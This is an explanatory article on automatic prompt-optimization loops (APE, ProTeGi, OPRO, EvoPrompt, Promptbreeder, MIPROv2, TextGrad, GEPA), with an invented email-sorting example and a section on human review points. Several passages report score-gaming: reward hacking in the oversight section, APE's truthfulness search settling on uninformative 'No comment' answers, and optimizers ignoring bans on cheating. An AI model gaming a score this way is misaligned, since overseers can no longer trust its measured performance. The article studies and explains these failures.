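# Automated prompt rewriting: how selection loops improve language model outputs, and how they can be overseen

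## What is a prompt-rewriting loop?

A prompt-rewriting loop is a computer program that improves the instructions given to a language model by trial and error. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The prompt usually contains an instruction and sometimes, according to *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025), a few worked examples. Companies that build products on a language model write a system prompt, the part of the prompt that applies to every request. For a long time, people wrote and revised prompts by hand. In a prompt-rewriting loop, a language model revises the prompt, and the program tries each new version on a set of tasks, scores it, and keeps the versions that score best. Researchers usually call this automatic prompt optimization.

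### Prompts and weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed after training, while the prompt can change with every request. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, distinguish knowledge stored in the weights, where people cannot read it, from knowledge written in the prompt in ordinary language.

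A new prompt changes behaviour without retraining because the model computes each word from all the text before it. In a transformer, the standard design, an attention layer first gathers information from the earlier text into a list of numbers, a vector. A second layer then multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, W. Call the vector *a* when the prompt is absent and *a*ₚ when it is present. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the prompt has the same effect as adding this patch to the weights:

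$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_P - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)*a* = W*a* + W(*a*ₚ − *a*) = W*a*ₚ, which is what the layer computes when the prompt is there. The patch is a mathematical equivalent that the computer never carries out. It differs for every word and disappears when the prompt is removed. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to current designs and tested it on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. When they removed the prompt and recomputed the patch for each word, the model produced the same text as before. The algebra holds for any prompt, including gibberish, so it doesn't help predict which wording will work best.

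People find out which prompt wording works best by trying, and how much the wording matters varies. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this moved the scores of three small models by 18 to 29 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an @ sign.

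Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the prompt made almost no difference for newer models that reason before they answer. He tested them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three very different prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with one letter. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.8% with every prompt. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, and an exam question contains everything needed to answer it. A prompt can add more when the task depends on information the model would not otherwise have, such as which of a firm's folders a complaint belongs in.

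### The loop and its objective

The loop starts from a seed prompt, usually one that a person wrote. It then repeatedly makes a variant of a prompt, scores the variant on some tasks, and decides whether to keep it. Each version that the loop may keep or discard is called a candidate. Later variants start from a prompt that the loop kept, so they inherit useful sentences found earlier. Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, likens this structure to a classical genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. But a genetic algorithm creates variation by flipping bits at random, whereas here a language model rewrites the text after reading about past failures.

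Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the paper behind one widely used loop, state the objective formally. With the weights held fixed, it comes to this:

$$P^{*}=\arg\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\mathrm{LLM}(P,x),\,m)\big]\quad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here *x* is a task and *m* is whatever scoring requires, such as a reference answer. The score μ runs from 0 to 1, and 𝒯 is the distribution from which tasks come. A rollout is one run of the model on one task, with its score. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest expected score on future tasks within a fixed number of rollouts. Nobody can compute that expectation because the tasks have not arrived yet, so the loop uses average scores on a sample of tasks. The loop also has no gradient to follow. *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) treats both the model and the score as black boxes,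 so the only option is to propose a prompt and test it.

A prompt-rewriting loop uses up to three models. The executor model does the task while following a candidate prompt. The optimizer model reads what went wrong and writes the next candidate. A judge model grades the outputs when a simpler check isn't enough. Open-ended writing usually needs a judge, but sorting emails doesn't, because a program can compare the chosen folder with the correct one. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a study of how wording affects quality, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model grade another's answers from 1 to 100. Accuracy counted for 30% of the grade, relevance for 25%, and three other qualities for the rest. A loop that used this grade as its score would select prompts according to the weights somebody had chosen.

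One model can fill several roles. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as both executor and optimizer in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. Biddulph and Carroll instead paired a small executor with some of the strongest models then available as optimizers, which was practical because the optimizer runs far less often than the executor.

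The tasks are split into three separate sets. The loop collects failures on the training set and passes them to the optimizer. It then chooses among candidate prompts by their scores on the validation set. The test set is used only at the end, to measure the winning prompt. This separation matters because a rewrite can overfit the examples it was based on, and because a candidate may win on the validation set partly by luck.

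### An invented example

Suppose a furniture shop wants a model to sort customer emails. The shop, the emails and the numbers here are invented. Staff have already sorted a stock of old emails by hand, and the score is the share that the model puts in the same folder as the staff did. The validation set and the test set hold 50 emails each. The seed prompt reads:

> Sort this email into one folder: Returns, Delivery, Billing or Other.

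It gets 34 of the 50 validation emails right.

In round one the executor sorts five training emails and gets three right. It files "The table came with a cracked leg, I want my money back" under Billing, where the staff chose Returns. It files "I posted the chair back two weeks ago, where is my refund?" under Returns, where the staff chose Billing. The optimizer's diagnosis is that the prompt lacks a rule for emails that mention both goods and money. It adds:

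> Go by what the customer wants to happen next. If the customer still has the goods and wants to send them back, choose Returns. If the customer has sent them back and is waiting for money, choose Billing.

The new candidate gets all five right, so the loop tries it on the validation set, where it scores 39.

Round two starts from that candidate and draws five fresh emails. The one failure is a complaint that the driver left a parcel in the rain, which went to Other instead of Delivery. The optimizer adds a blunt rule:

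> If the email mentions a parcel or a driver, choose Delivery.

That corrects the result for the complaint but causes an error on another email in the batch, from a customer who received the wrong lamp and wants to return it. The score is still four out of five, so the loop discards the rewrite.

Round three goes back to the candidate from round one. Of five more emails it misfiles a request for a copy of an invoice and a change of address, both under Other. The optimizer adds:

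> Billing includes requests for invoices. Delivery includes changes of address. Choose Other only if no other folder fits.

| Round | Correct in batch of five, before and after | Correct on validation set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | 34 of 50 (68%) | starting point |
| 1 | 3, then 5 | 39 of 50 (78%) | kept |
| 2 | 4, then 4 | not run | discarded |
| 3 | 3, then 5 | 43 of 50 (86%) | kept |

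The budget is spent, so the loop returns the prompt from round three. On the test set, the seed prompt gets 35 of 50 right and the final prompt gets 41, a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 18 on the validation set. The rule about drivers was in a rejected candidate and is not in the final prompt, though the final prompt's last sentence may cover the case.

Only 15 of the search's 180 rollouts gave the optimizer material to work with, and the other 165 were used to check prompts. This proportion is realistic, as Wang and colleagues say that selection often accounts for more than 90% of the total.

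DSPy's *Tutorial* describes a real run on the same sort of task, using DSPy's software library for building programs out of language models. The program had to label the urgency, sentiment and subject of emails sent to a facilities company. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano was the executor and its larger GPT-5 was the optimizer, with 66 emails for training, 66 for validation and 68 for the test. The seed prompt for urgency was "Read the provided message and determine the urgency." The final prompt was about 300 words long. It included lists of what makes a message urgent, such as a gas leak or a loss of power, and a warning that polite phrases such as "prompt assistance" do not make it urgent.

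The first two rewrites scored no higher than the prompts they revised on a batch of three emails, and the loop dropped them. The third did slightly better on its batch but slightly worse on validation, 71.2% against 72.1%. The loop kept it anyway, and the next rewrite built on it and reached 79.2%. By the end, the score on the test emails had risen from 75.4% to 87.0%. These results come from one run in a tutorial meant to demonstrate the tool. Krazius and colleagues ran three rounds of a similar loop on six public benchmarks and found no average gain.

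### Fine-tuning and self-correction

Fine-tuning also adapts a model to a task, but through further training, which changes the weights. When the training signal is a score, the method is reinforcement learning, which Agrawal and colleagues say usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts per task. They add that many users cannot fine-tune the largest models. A prompt-rewriting loop produces text instead. Its owner can undo a change by restoring the old version or, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest, read the final prompt and delete the parts that should not be there. In their experiments, a language model did this editing in place of a person.

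A model can also criticise and revise an answer it has just given, a technique that Su and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Madaan and others. The revision affects only that answer. Reflexion, a method that Sen mentions, also feeds the model's written self-criticism into its later attempts. A prompt-rewriting loop changes the instruction for every future task, and it keeps the change only if a score over many tasks supports it. A bad rule in the furniture shop's prompt would therefore misfile every email it fits, whereas a badly revised reply would affect only one customer.

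### Where a person can decide

People can steer such a loop at five points: the seed prompt, the score, the limits on edits, each candidate, and the release.

The seed prompt sets the task and the search's starting point. The score has more influence because the loop keeps whatever raises it, including tricks that don't serve the real purpose. This failure is called reward hacking. Whoever sets the score also supplies the tasks and reference answers behind it. In the furniture shop, these come from the staff who sorted the old emails, so the reference answers include the staff's mistakes.

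Limits on edits restrict what the optimizer may change. Krazius and colleagues told their optimizer to preserve the task and the output format. Sen's template includes a ban on cheating, written in capital letters, and a stopping rule. The loop then runs without human involvement. A language model may not follow such instructions. Limits are more reliable when ordinary code enforces them, for instance by rejecting any candidate that lacks a required paragraph.

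A person can also judge the candidates as the loop produces them. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes a system for filtering online comments in which users review and choose among the rewrites. Their choices did not significantly improve performance over the fully automatic loop, but the participants were only imagining that they managed a YouTube channel, and several just fixed the first mistake they saw.

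The release is the decision to let a prompt govern real requests. Until then a candidate has acted only on test material.

Case-by-case approval means that a person reviews the text of each changed prompt and accepts it before it takes effect, either at the candidate stage or, at the latest, at release. Choosing the seed prompt, the score or the limits on edits does not count, because those choices apply to all candidates in advance and can be made without reading any of them.

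How much work approval takes depends on whether a reviewer approves every rewrite the loop keeps or only the final release. The DSPy run went through 39 rounds in just under an hour and kept 21 rewrites, many of them a page long. Approving each one would have meant 21 readings, while approving only the release would have meant one reading of the final set of prompts. If a loop runs on a live system and puts each kept rewrite straight into use, every kept rewrite is also a release, so the reviewer has to keep pace with the loop.

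## How did the first methods rewrite and select prompts?

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earliest well-known method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). Its optimizer works backwards from examples of the task done correctly, without the existing prompt and mistakes that the optimizer in the furniture shop read. Six more methods followed by the end of 2024. They differ mainly in what the optimizer reads before it writes and in how the program decides which candidates to keep.

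### APE: guessing the instruction

In APE, the optimizer reads a short story about a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each, such as "cougar" for the input "cougar, flea". The story ends with "The instruction was", and the optimizer completes the sentence, ideally with something like "name the larger animal".

Language models generate text partly at random, so repeating the request produces different instructions. APE collects 50 by default and tests each one on a few training examples. It drops the low-scoring ones, tests the rest on more examples, and returns the instruction with the highest score.

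Zhou and colleagues tested APE in November 2022 on 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals. The executor was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following model. APE matched or beat the human-written instruction on every task. Its average score was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human-written instructions, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. When the researchers scored instructions by the truthfulness of the answers to another set of questions, the search found instructions that led to answers such as "No comment", which are never false but tell the reader very little.

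Zhou and colleagues also tried a loop in which the optimizer reworded the best instructions without changing their meaning. The candidates improved as a group for about three rounds, but the top score hardly changed. They therefore left the extra rounds out of the standard version, which generates candidates once and selects the best. Later methods replaced this single pass with a loop by giving the optimizer more information than the wording of a good prompt.

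### ProTeGi: criticism as a gradient

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that guides the rewriting with written criticism. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would raise the error, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A prompt has no such numbers, so ProTeGi uses the criticism instead, called a textual gradient.

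In each round, the program first runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors. The optimizer reads the prompt with four errors at a time and writes four possible reasons why the prompt led to them. It then edits the prompt to address each reason, and rewords each edited version twice to get more candidates. The program repeats this for every prompt it has kept.

ProTeGi keeps four prompts after each round, a procedure known as beam search. A prompt that is only second best now can still lead to the best one later. Testing every candidate on all the data would cost too much, so the program treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each candidate is a machine with an unknown payout, and each test is one pull of the lever. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried picks the next candidate to test like this:

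$$p_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{p}\left[Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}\right]$$

*Q*(*p*) is the candidate's average score so far, *N*(*p*) is the number of examples it has been tested on, and *t* is the number of testing rounds. The second term is large for candidates with few tests, so a single low score doesn't eliminate a candidate. The constant *c* sets the weight of this term.

In May 2023 Pryzant and colleagues reported that ProTeGi improved on the initial prompt by up to 31%, and by 15.3% on average, across four classification tasks, including spotting messages that try to make a chatbot break its rules. It also beat undirected rewording, the kind used in APE's extra rounds, by 3.9% on average. The evidence for beam search itself is weaker. On the chatbot task, beam search scored 0.85 and following a single prompt scored 0.82, but each of the three trials had only 150 test examples.

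### OPRO: learning from past scores

In September 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues presented OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. OPRO rewrites prompts without criticizing them first. The optimizer reads the 20 best prompts found so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, and three sample tasks with correct answers. Eight times per step, it writes a new prompt that should differ from the old ones and score as high as possible. The program scores the new prompts on a fixed sample of training tasks, and any that rank among the best 20 appear in the next step. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) describes ProTeGi's feedback as explicit and OPRO's scores as an indirect guide for the search.

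Yang and colleagues ran OPRO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the executor. The seed prompt, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the training sample. By step 6 the optimizer had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. At step 107 it wrote "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This prompt scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt that people had found by hand.

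These results contradict Zhou and colleagues' view that further rounds add little. When Yang and colleagues had the optimizer write 50 prompts at once, none beat the seed, but five steps of eight prompts reached 76.3% on the test set. The results probably differ because APE's extra rounds only reworded good instructions, whereas OPRO's optimizer could compare good and bad ones and try something different. Hiding the scores made OPRO worse. Replacing the random sample tasks with tasks that earlier prompts had failed made little difference, which suggests that the optimizers of 2023 learned little from errors unless a separate step prompted them to diagnose the errors.

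The experiments also showed that a prompt's advantage can depend on the model. APE had found a prompt beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which beat "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K with InstructGPT, 43.0% to 40.7%. With PaLM 2-L, APE's prompt did worse, scoring 58.8% against 71.8%. Results also depend on which model serves as the optimizer. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and reported that small models are limited as optimizers.

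### EvoPrompt: mutation and crossover

EvoPrompt, released by Guo and colleagues, also in September 2023, takes its operations from evolutionary algorithms, such as genetic algorithms, which work on a population of solutions at once. Mutation changes one solution, and crossover combines two. The optimizer performs both by following a fixed instruction.

The furniture shop's seed prompt can show how these operations differ from a criticism-based edit. The prompt was:

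> Sort this email into one folder: Returns, Delivery, Billing or Other.

A mutation rewrites it without looking at any results:

> Read the customer's email and decide where it belongs: Returns, Delivery, Billing or Other.

Crossover needs a second parent. Suppose the population also contains "Work out what the customer is asking for, then name the folder." The child takes something from each:

> Work out what the customer is asking for, then sort the email into one folder: Returns, Delivery, Billing or Other.

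For a criticism-based edit, the optimizer first reads some errors. Suppose the executor misfiled several emails that raised two matters at once, each time going by whichever came first. The criticism is that the prompt has no rule for such emails, and the edit supplies one:

> Sort this email into one folder: Returns, Delivery, Billing or Other. If it raises two matters, go by the one the customer needs settled first.

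Only the last version contains something learned from the emails. The other two may still score higher, because wording can change results for reasons that aren't apparent from the text.

EvoPrompt has two versions. In the genetic version, the optimizer combines two parent prompts and then mutates the result. In the version named after differential evolution, another standard search method, the optimizer identifies the parts that differ between two prompts and mutates them. In both versions, a prompt's score determines whether it stays in the population.

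Crossover assumes that a mixture of good prompts is likely to be good, which doesn't always hold. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% accuracy for "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together". The obvious combination, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%. The selection loop would discard this prompt, but only after using rollouts to test it.

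Yang and colleagues also compared EvoPrompt with their own method, OPRO. Both versions of EvoPrompt made results on GSM8K worse when they started from two generic prompts. On questions about sports, with seeds that named the task, the differential version did find better prompts, but its progress was less steady than OPRO's. Yang and colleagues attributed EvoPrompt's weaker performance to the lack of sample tasks, since its optimizer knows only what the parent prompts mention about the task. The generic seeds also put EvoPrompt at a disadvantage, because Guo and colleagues had designed it to start from good handwritten prompts.

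### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions for mutation

In EvoPrompt, a person writes the instruction for mutating, and it never changes. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let that instruction evolve as well. They distinguish a task prompt *P*, which the executor follows, from a mutation prompt *M*, which tells the optimizer how to change a task prompt. "Make a variant of the prompt" is a mutation prompt. So is a request to explain the instruction as if to a child. The optimizer reads the two texts one after the other and writes a new task prompt:

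$$P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P)$$

A mutation prompt is itself an instruction in ordinary language, so the optimizer can rewrite it in the same way:

$$M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M)$$

*H* is the hyper-mutation prompt: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". A person wrote it, and it stays fixed.

The population has 50 units. A unit usually contains one mutation prompt and two task prompts, which the executor applies one after the other. To create the first units, the optimizer combines a short description of the task with a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as advice to break the problem into parts.

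The program selects units by tournament. It picks two, scores the task prompts of each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. One of nine operators, chosen at random, makes the mutation. Some change a task prompt directly. Others ask the optimizer to continue a list of prompts from the population, or to guess the instruction from a correct worked answer, as in APE. Two operators produce a new mutation prompt.

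For example, the winning unit might contain the task prompt "Solve the math word problem" and the mutation prompt "Make a variant of the prompt". Hyper-mutation could turn the mutation prompt into "Rewrite the prompt so that every step is explicit". The optimizer immediately applies the new mutation prompt to the task prompt, which becomes "Solve the math word problem, writing out every step". The copy that replaces the losing unit contains both new prompts.

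In the copy's next tournament, the program scores only the task prompts. The mutation prompt spreads if the task prompts it helps produce keep winning, and it disappears with its unit if they lose. Selection therefore favours good mutation prompts indirectly, and a poor one can survive for a while alongside a strong task prompt.

Promptbreeder's self-reference is limited. The optimizer's weights, the hyper-mutation prompt, the list of operators and the scoring method do not change. Fernando and colleagues note that Promptbreeder finds new ways to generate variants but not to evaluate them.

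Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, beating the 80.2% reached by OPRO, which was released the same month. Its best prompt was just the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. The search took a lot of computation, usually 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations of 100 questions each per run.

It is less clear that the loop got better at improving prompts. In one GSM8K run, the most successful mutation prompt was almost identical to the handwritten hyper-mutation prompt, and produced a better task prompt in 24% of its uses. The most productive operator, which succeeded 42% of the time, wrote a new mutation prompt from the task description without using any earlier ones. Refining an existing mutation prompt succeeded 23% of the time, and direct mutation 12%. These figures suggest that writing new mutation prompts helped more than refining existing ones. Even so, removing any of the self-referential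 operators made results worse in nearly all of Fernando and colleagues' tests.

### MIPROv2 and TextGrad: programs with several steps

Many applications call a language model several times for one request. The furniture shop might use one prompt to summarise each email and another to choose a folder from the summary. The score covers only the final folder, so the loop has to identify which prompt caused an error. Two methods from 2024 do this in different ways.

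MIPRO, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, is part of the DSPy software library, which now includes a second version, MIPROv2. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) describes it as a joint search over instructions and worked examples. The optimizer first writes several candidate instructions for each step of the program and collects worked examples from the program's successful runs on training tasks. It then chooses from these two lists.

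A two-step program with ten instructions and ten sets of examples to choose from at each step has 100 options per step and 10,000 combinations overall. MIPROv2 searches these using Bayesian optimization. It tests a few combinations and fits a statistical model to their scores, and the model predicts which untested combinations are likely to do well. MIPROv2 then tests some of those, updates the model and repeats. If an instruction keeps appearing in high-scoring combinations, the model predicts higher scores for other combinations that include it, even though nobody has scored its step separately.

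TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, passes criticism backwards through the program instead. It extends ProTeGi's analogy to the chain rule, the rule in calculus for working out how a change carries through several steps. Let θ be a prompt, ŷ the output it produces and *L* the evaluation of that output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

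TextGrad replaces the derivatives with questions to a language model. The first asks how the output should change to get a better evaluation, and the next asks how the prompt should change to produce that output. Suppose an email to the shop about a broken chair has landed in the Billing folder. The first piece of feedback is that the folder should have been Returns. One step back, the feedback is that the summary should have mentioned that the customer still has the chair. Another step back, it is that the summarising prompt should ask where the goods are. The optimizer then rewrites that prompt.

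Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether such feedback behaves like a gradient. If it does, feedback based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. They ran the loop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and deliberately gave it incorrect reference answers. The final prompts did not do significantly worse. Replacing the chain of questions with a single request for a better prompt also made no significant difference, except on the logic puzzles, where the chain did better when the program accepted each rewrite without a validation check.

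Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers within the length limit. Such advice doesn't depend on the correct answer to any particular question. Their tests could reliably detect only large effects, so wrong answers may still do some harm. The result is also weak evidence about tasks such as the shop's, where the useful rules come from the reference answers.

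### How the methods compare

| Method | Source of variation | Selection rule | Information the optimizer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE (2022) | Guesses at the instruction, with optional rewording | Drop low scorers in stages, return the best | Inputs with correct outputs |
| ProTeGi (2023) | Edits that answer a criticism, then rewording | Keep four after bandit tests | Current prompt and its errors |
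| OPRO (2023) | New prompts | Keep the best 20 on the list | Past prompts with scores, sample tasks |
| EvoPrompt (2023) | Crossover and mutation | Higher scorers stay in the population | Parent prompts |
| Promptbreeder (2023) | Nine operators and evolving mutation prompts | Mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser | Depends on the operator: task description, earlier prompts or a correct worked answer |
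| MIPROv2 (2024) | Combinations of instructions and worked examples | A statistical model picks combinations to test, and the best wins | Training tasks and successful runs, before the search starts |
| TextGrad (2024) | Edits that answer criticism passed back through the program | New version replaces the old, sometimes only after a validation check | Outputs and criticism at each step |

Zhou and Cheng varied which examples the optimizer saw (the last column) and kept the search procedure fixed. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as both executor and optimizer on five sets of tasks. Showing the optimizer only failures, as ProTeGi does, raised test scores by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when it saw no examples. Most of the 8.0-point gain came from competition maths, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, showing only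 failures lowered the score by 3.1 points. Each figure comes from a single search, so a repeat could rank the methods differently.

Today's loops combine these ideas. GEPA (2025), covered in the next section, pairs written diagnoses of failures with an evolving set of prompts. Other loops revise the whole harness, meaning everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including tools and control code. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that one such loop raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of programming tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. The record prompts of 2023 are now much less useful because they mostly got models to reason before answering, which newer models, such as those in Ku's law school tests, do anyway.

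### Which models search well?

All of these methods depend on the model that writes the candidates. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models in that role, using the same evolutionary loop for each. Two of the eight tasks were to improve prompts, one for summarising dialogues and one for simplifying text. The others involved planning routes, finding equations and packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations each time, and together the models produced about 72,000 candidates.

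Models that solved the tasks well at the first attempt tended to finish with better results, but there were large exceptions. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the scores to make tasks comparable. Without search, GPT-4o averaged 53.3 and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters averaged 42.8. After the search, the Mistral model had the highest average of all 15 models, 81.6, and GPT-4o had 77.4. On the two prompt tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored highest with 95.9, compared with 70.9 for GPT-4o. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so this ranking doesn't show which current model to choose.

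Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models search. The successful models made small changes that often improved on the candidates they started from, and they increasingly concentrated on one promising area. The weaker models kept jumping to unrelated ideas and had occasional successes followed by long periods without progress. Novelty, measured as the distance from the nearest earlier candidate, did not predict the final result and helped only while the search as a whole stayed concentrated.

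The most useful measure was the share of new candidates that beat the ones they came from. First-attempt ability and the size of the changes together explained 20% of the variation in final results, and adding this measure raised that to 37%. A search that often improves on its starting points will usually end with a good score, so this correlation alone doesn't show what makes a model good at searching.

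Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which a second model wrote some of the candidates. This model was about as good at the task but worse at making small improvements. On routing and packing problems, results worsened steadily as the second model's share of the candidates grew. The effect on prompts was weaker and less consistent.

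## How does reflective prompt evolution (GEPA) work?

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt-rewriting loop that Agrawal and colleagues released in July 2025. Like ProTeGi, it has a model write a diagnosis of failures and then rewrite the prompt. But GEPA's optimizer also receives a full record of how the executor reached each answer, along with written comments on the result. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on some task, even if its average score is poor. Researchers now routinely test new loops against GEPA, and in 2026 several of them found weaknesses in it.

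### One round, step by step

GEPA works on programs that call a language model in one or more steps, called modules. Each module has its own prompt, and a candidate is a complete set of prompts, one per module. The furniture shop's two-step program, for example, has a summarising module and a folder module. The user supplies the program, the tasks, a budget of rollouts and a feedback function, which returns a score and a written comment for each output. GEPA then proceeds as follows:

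1. Split the tasks into a training set and a validation set.
2. Run the seed candidate on every validation task and record each score separately.
3. Pick a parent from the pool of candidates. At first the pool contains only the seed.
4. Pick one of the parent's modules. The modules take turns.
5. Run the parent on a small batch of training tasks. Save the scores, the comments and the trace, meaning what the module received, how it reasoned and what it produced.
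6. Give the optimizer these records and the module's current prompt, and have it write a new prompt. The child is a copy of the parent with this one prompt replaced.
7. Run the child on the same batch. If it doesn't score higher than the parent, discard it and return to step 3.
8. Otherwise add the child to the pool, run it on every validation task, record the scores and return to step 3.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

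The comments in step 5 matter because a score of zero doesn't show what went wrong. For a coding task, the comment can be the compiler's error message. For a document search task, it can list the documents the program hasn't found. People who grade outputs by hand can add their own explanations. The trace also helps locate the fault. For the misfiled email about the broken chair, the trace can show the optimizer directly that the summary left out the chair's location, without TextGrad's chain of questions.

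In step 6, the optimizer is instructed to work out what the task requires and record any useful strategy. It must also write down all the specialised facts it finds in the examples, because the executor may not have them later.

Step 7 saves rollouts. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the batch had three tasks and the validation set had 300, so a rejected child used 6 rollouts and an accepted one used 306. The total budget of 6,871 rollouts was enough to validate at most 21 children.

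The check is also unreliable. If the executor solves each of the three tasks half the time, a rewrite that has no effect will outscore its parent 34% of the time. A rewrite that raises the success rate to 60% will still fail the check more than half the time. A rewrite that passes stays in the pool even if it then does worse than its parent on validation, as happened in the DSPy run on facilities emails.

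### Picking a parent from the Pareto front

A loop that always rewrites the candidate with the best average can get stuck, because every new attempt is a variation on the same prompt. GEPA uses the separate validation scores to avoid this. Suppose three candidates have the following scores on four tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
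| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

GEPA first finds the candidates with the top score on each task. A and C tie for the top score on tasks 1 and 2, A alone leads task 3, and B alone leads task 4. GEPA then drops any candidate that is dominated, meaning that another candidate scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C because they tie on tasks 1, 2 and 4 and A scores higher on task 3. GEPA therefore drops C and keeps B, even though C's average score is twice B's.

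A and B remain, and they form the Pareto front. GEPA picks a parent from the front at random, with a probability proportional to *f*(*k*), the number of tasks that candidate *k* leads:

$$\Pr(k)=\frac{f(k)}{\sum_{j} f(j)}$$

A leads three tasks and B leads one, so their chances of being picked are 3/4 and 1/4. A loop that always picked the prompt with the best average score would pick A every time. A beam search with room for two prompts would keep A and C and lose B, the only candidate that solves task 4. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks, and B's children can build on it. B may also have solved task 4 by luck, since each candidate gets only one run per task.

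Agrawal and colleagues compared the three selection rules on four sets of tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and keeping the rest of the loop unchanged. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer has claims to check against Wikipedia. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the program has to get help from an outside model while revealing as little personal information as possible.

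| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, no search | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Always the best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 6.05 |
| Beam search, four prompts | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 5.11 |
| Pareto sampling | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 12.44 |

Pareto sampling did best on all four. In one search that always chose the prompt with the best average score, the loop found a single improvement and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it, without success. Agrawal and colleagues give only one score for each combination, so the difference of about one point between the two weaker rules means little, but Pareto sampling's lead is much larger.

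### Merging two candidates

GEPA can also make a child by merging two candidates, an optional step that applies only to programs with several modules. If one of the shop's candidates has a better summarising prompt than the seed and another has a better folder prompt, the merge step makes a child with both prompts.

GEPA's merge step combines two candidates that share an ancestor, where neither descends from the other and neither scores below that ancestor. At least one module must have a prompt that only one of the two has changed. The child gets the changed version of each such prompt. Where both candidates have changed the same prompt, the child gets the version from the candidate with the higher validation score. The merge copies whole prompts without a model rewriting them, whereas EvoPrompt's crossover blends the wording of two prompts.

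Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run. Merging raised the average score with GPT-4.1 mini by about one point and lowered it with Qwen3 8B by more than two. They think the merges came at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B, because merging should help most after the search has produced good candidates that differ from each other.

### From one line to detailed instructions

The program for HotpotQA searches Wikipedia twice. The first search uses the original question. A module then writes the query for the second search from the question and a summary of what the first search found. The seed prompt for this module only names the inputs and the output: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

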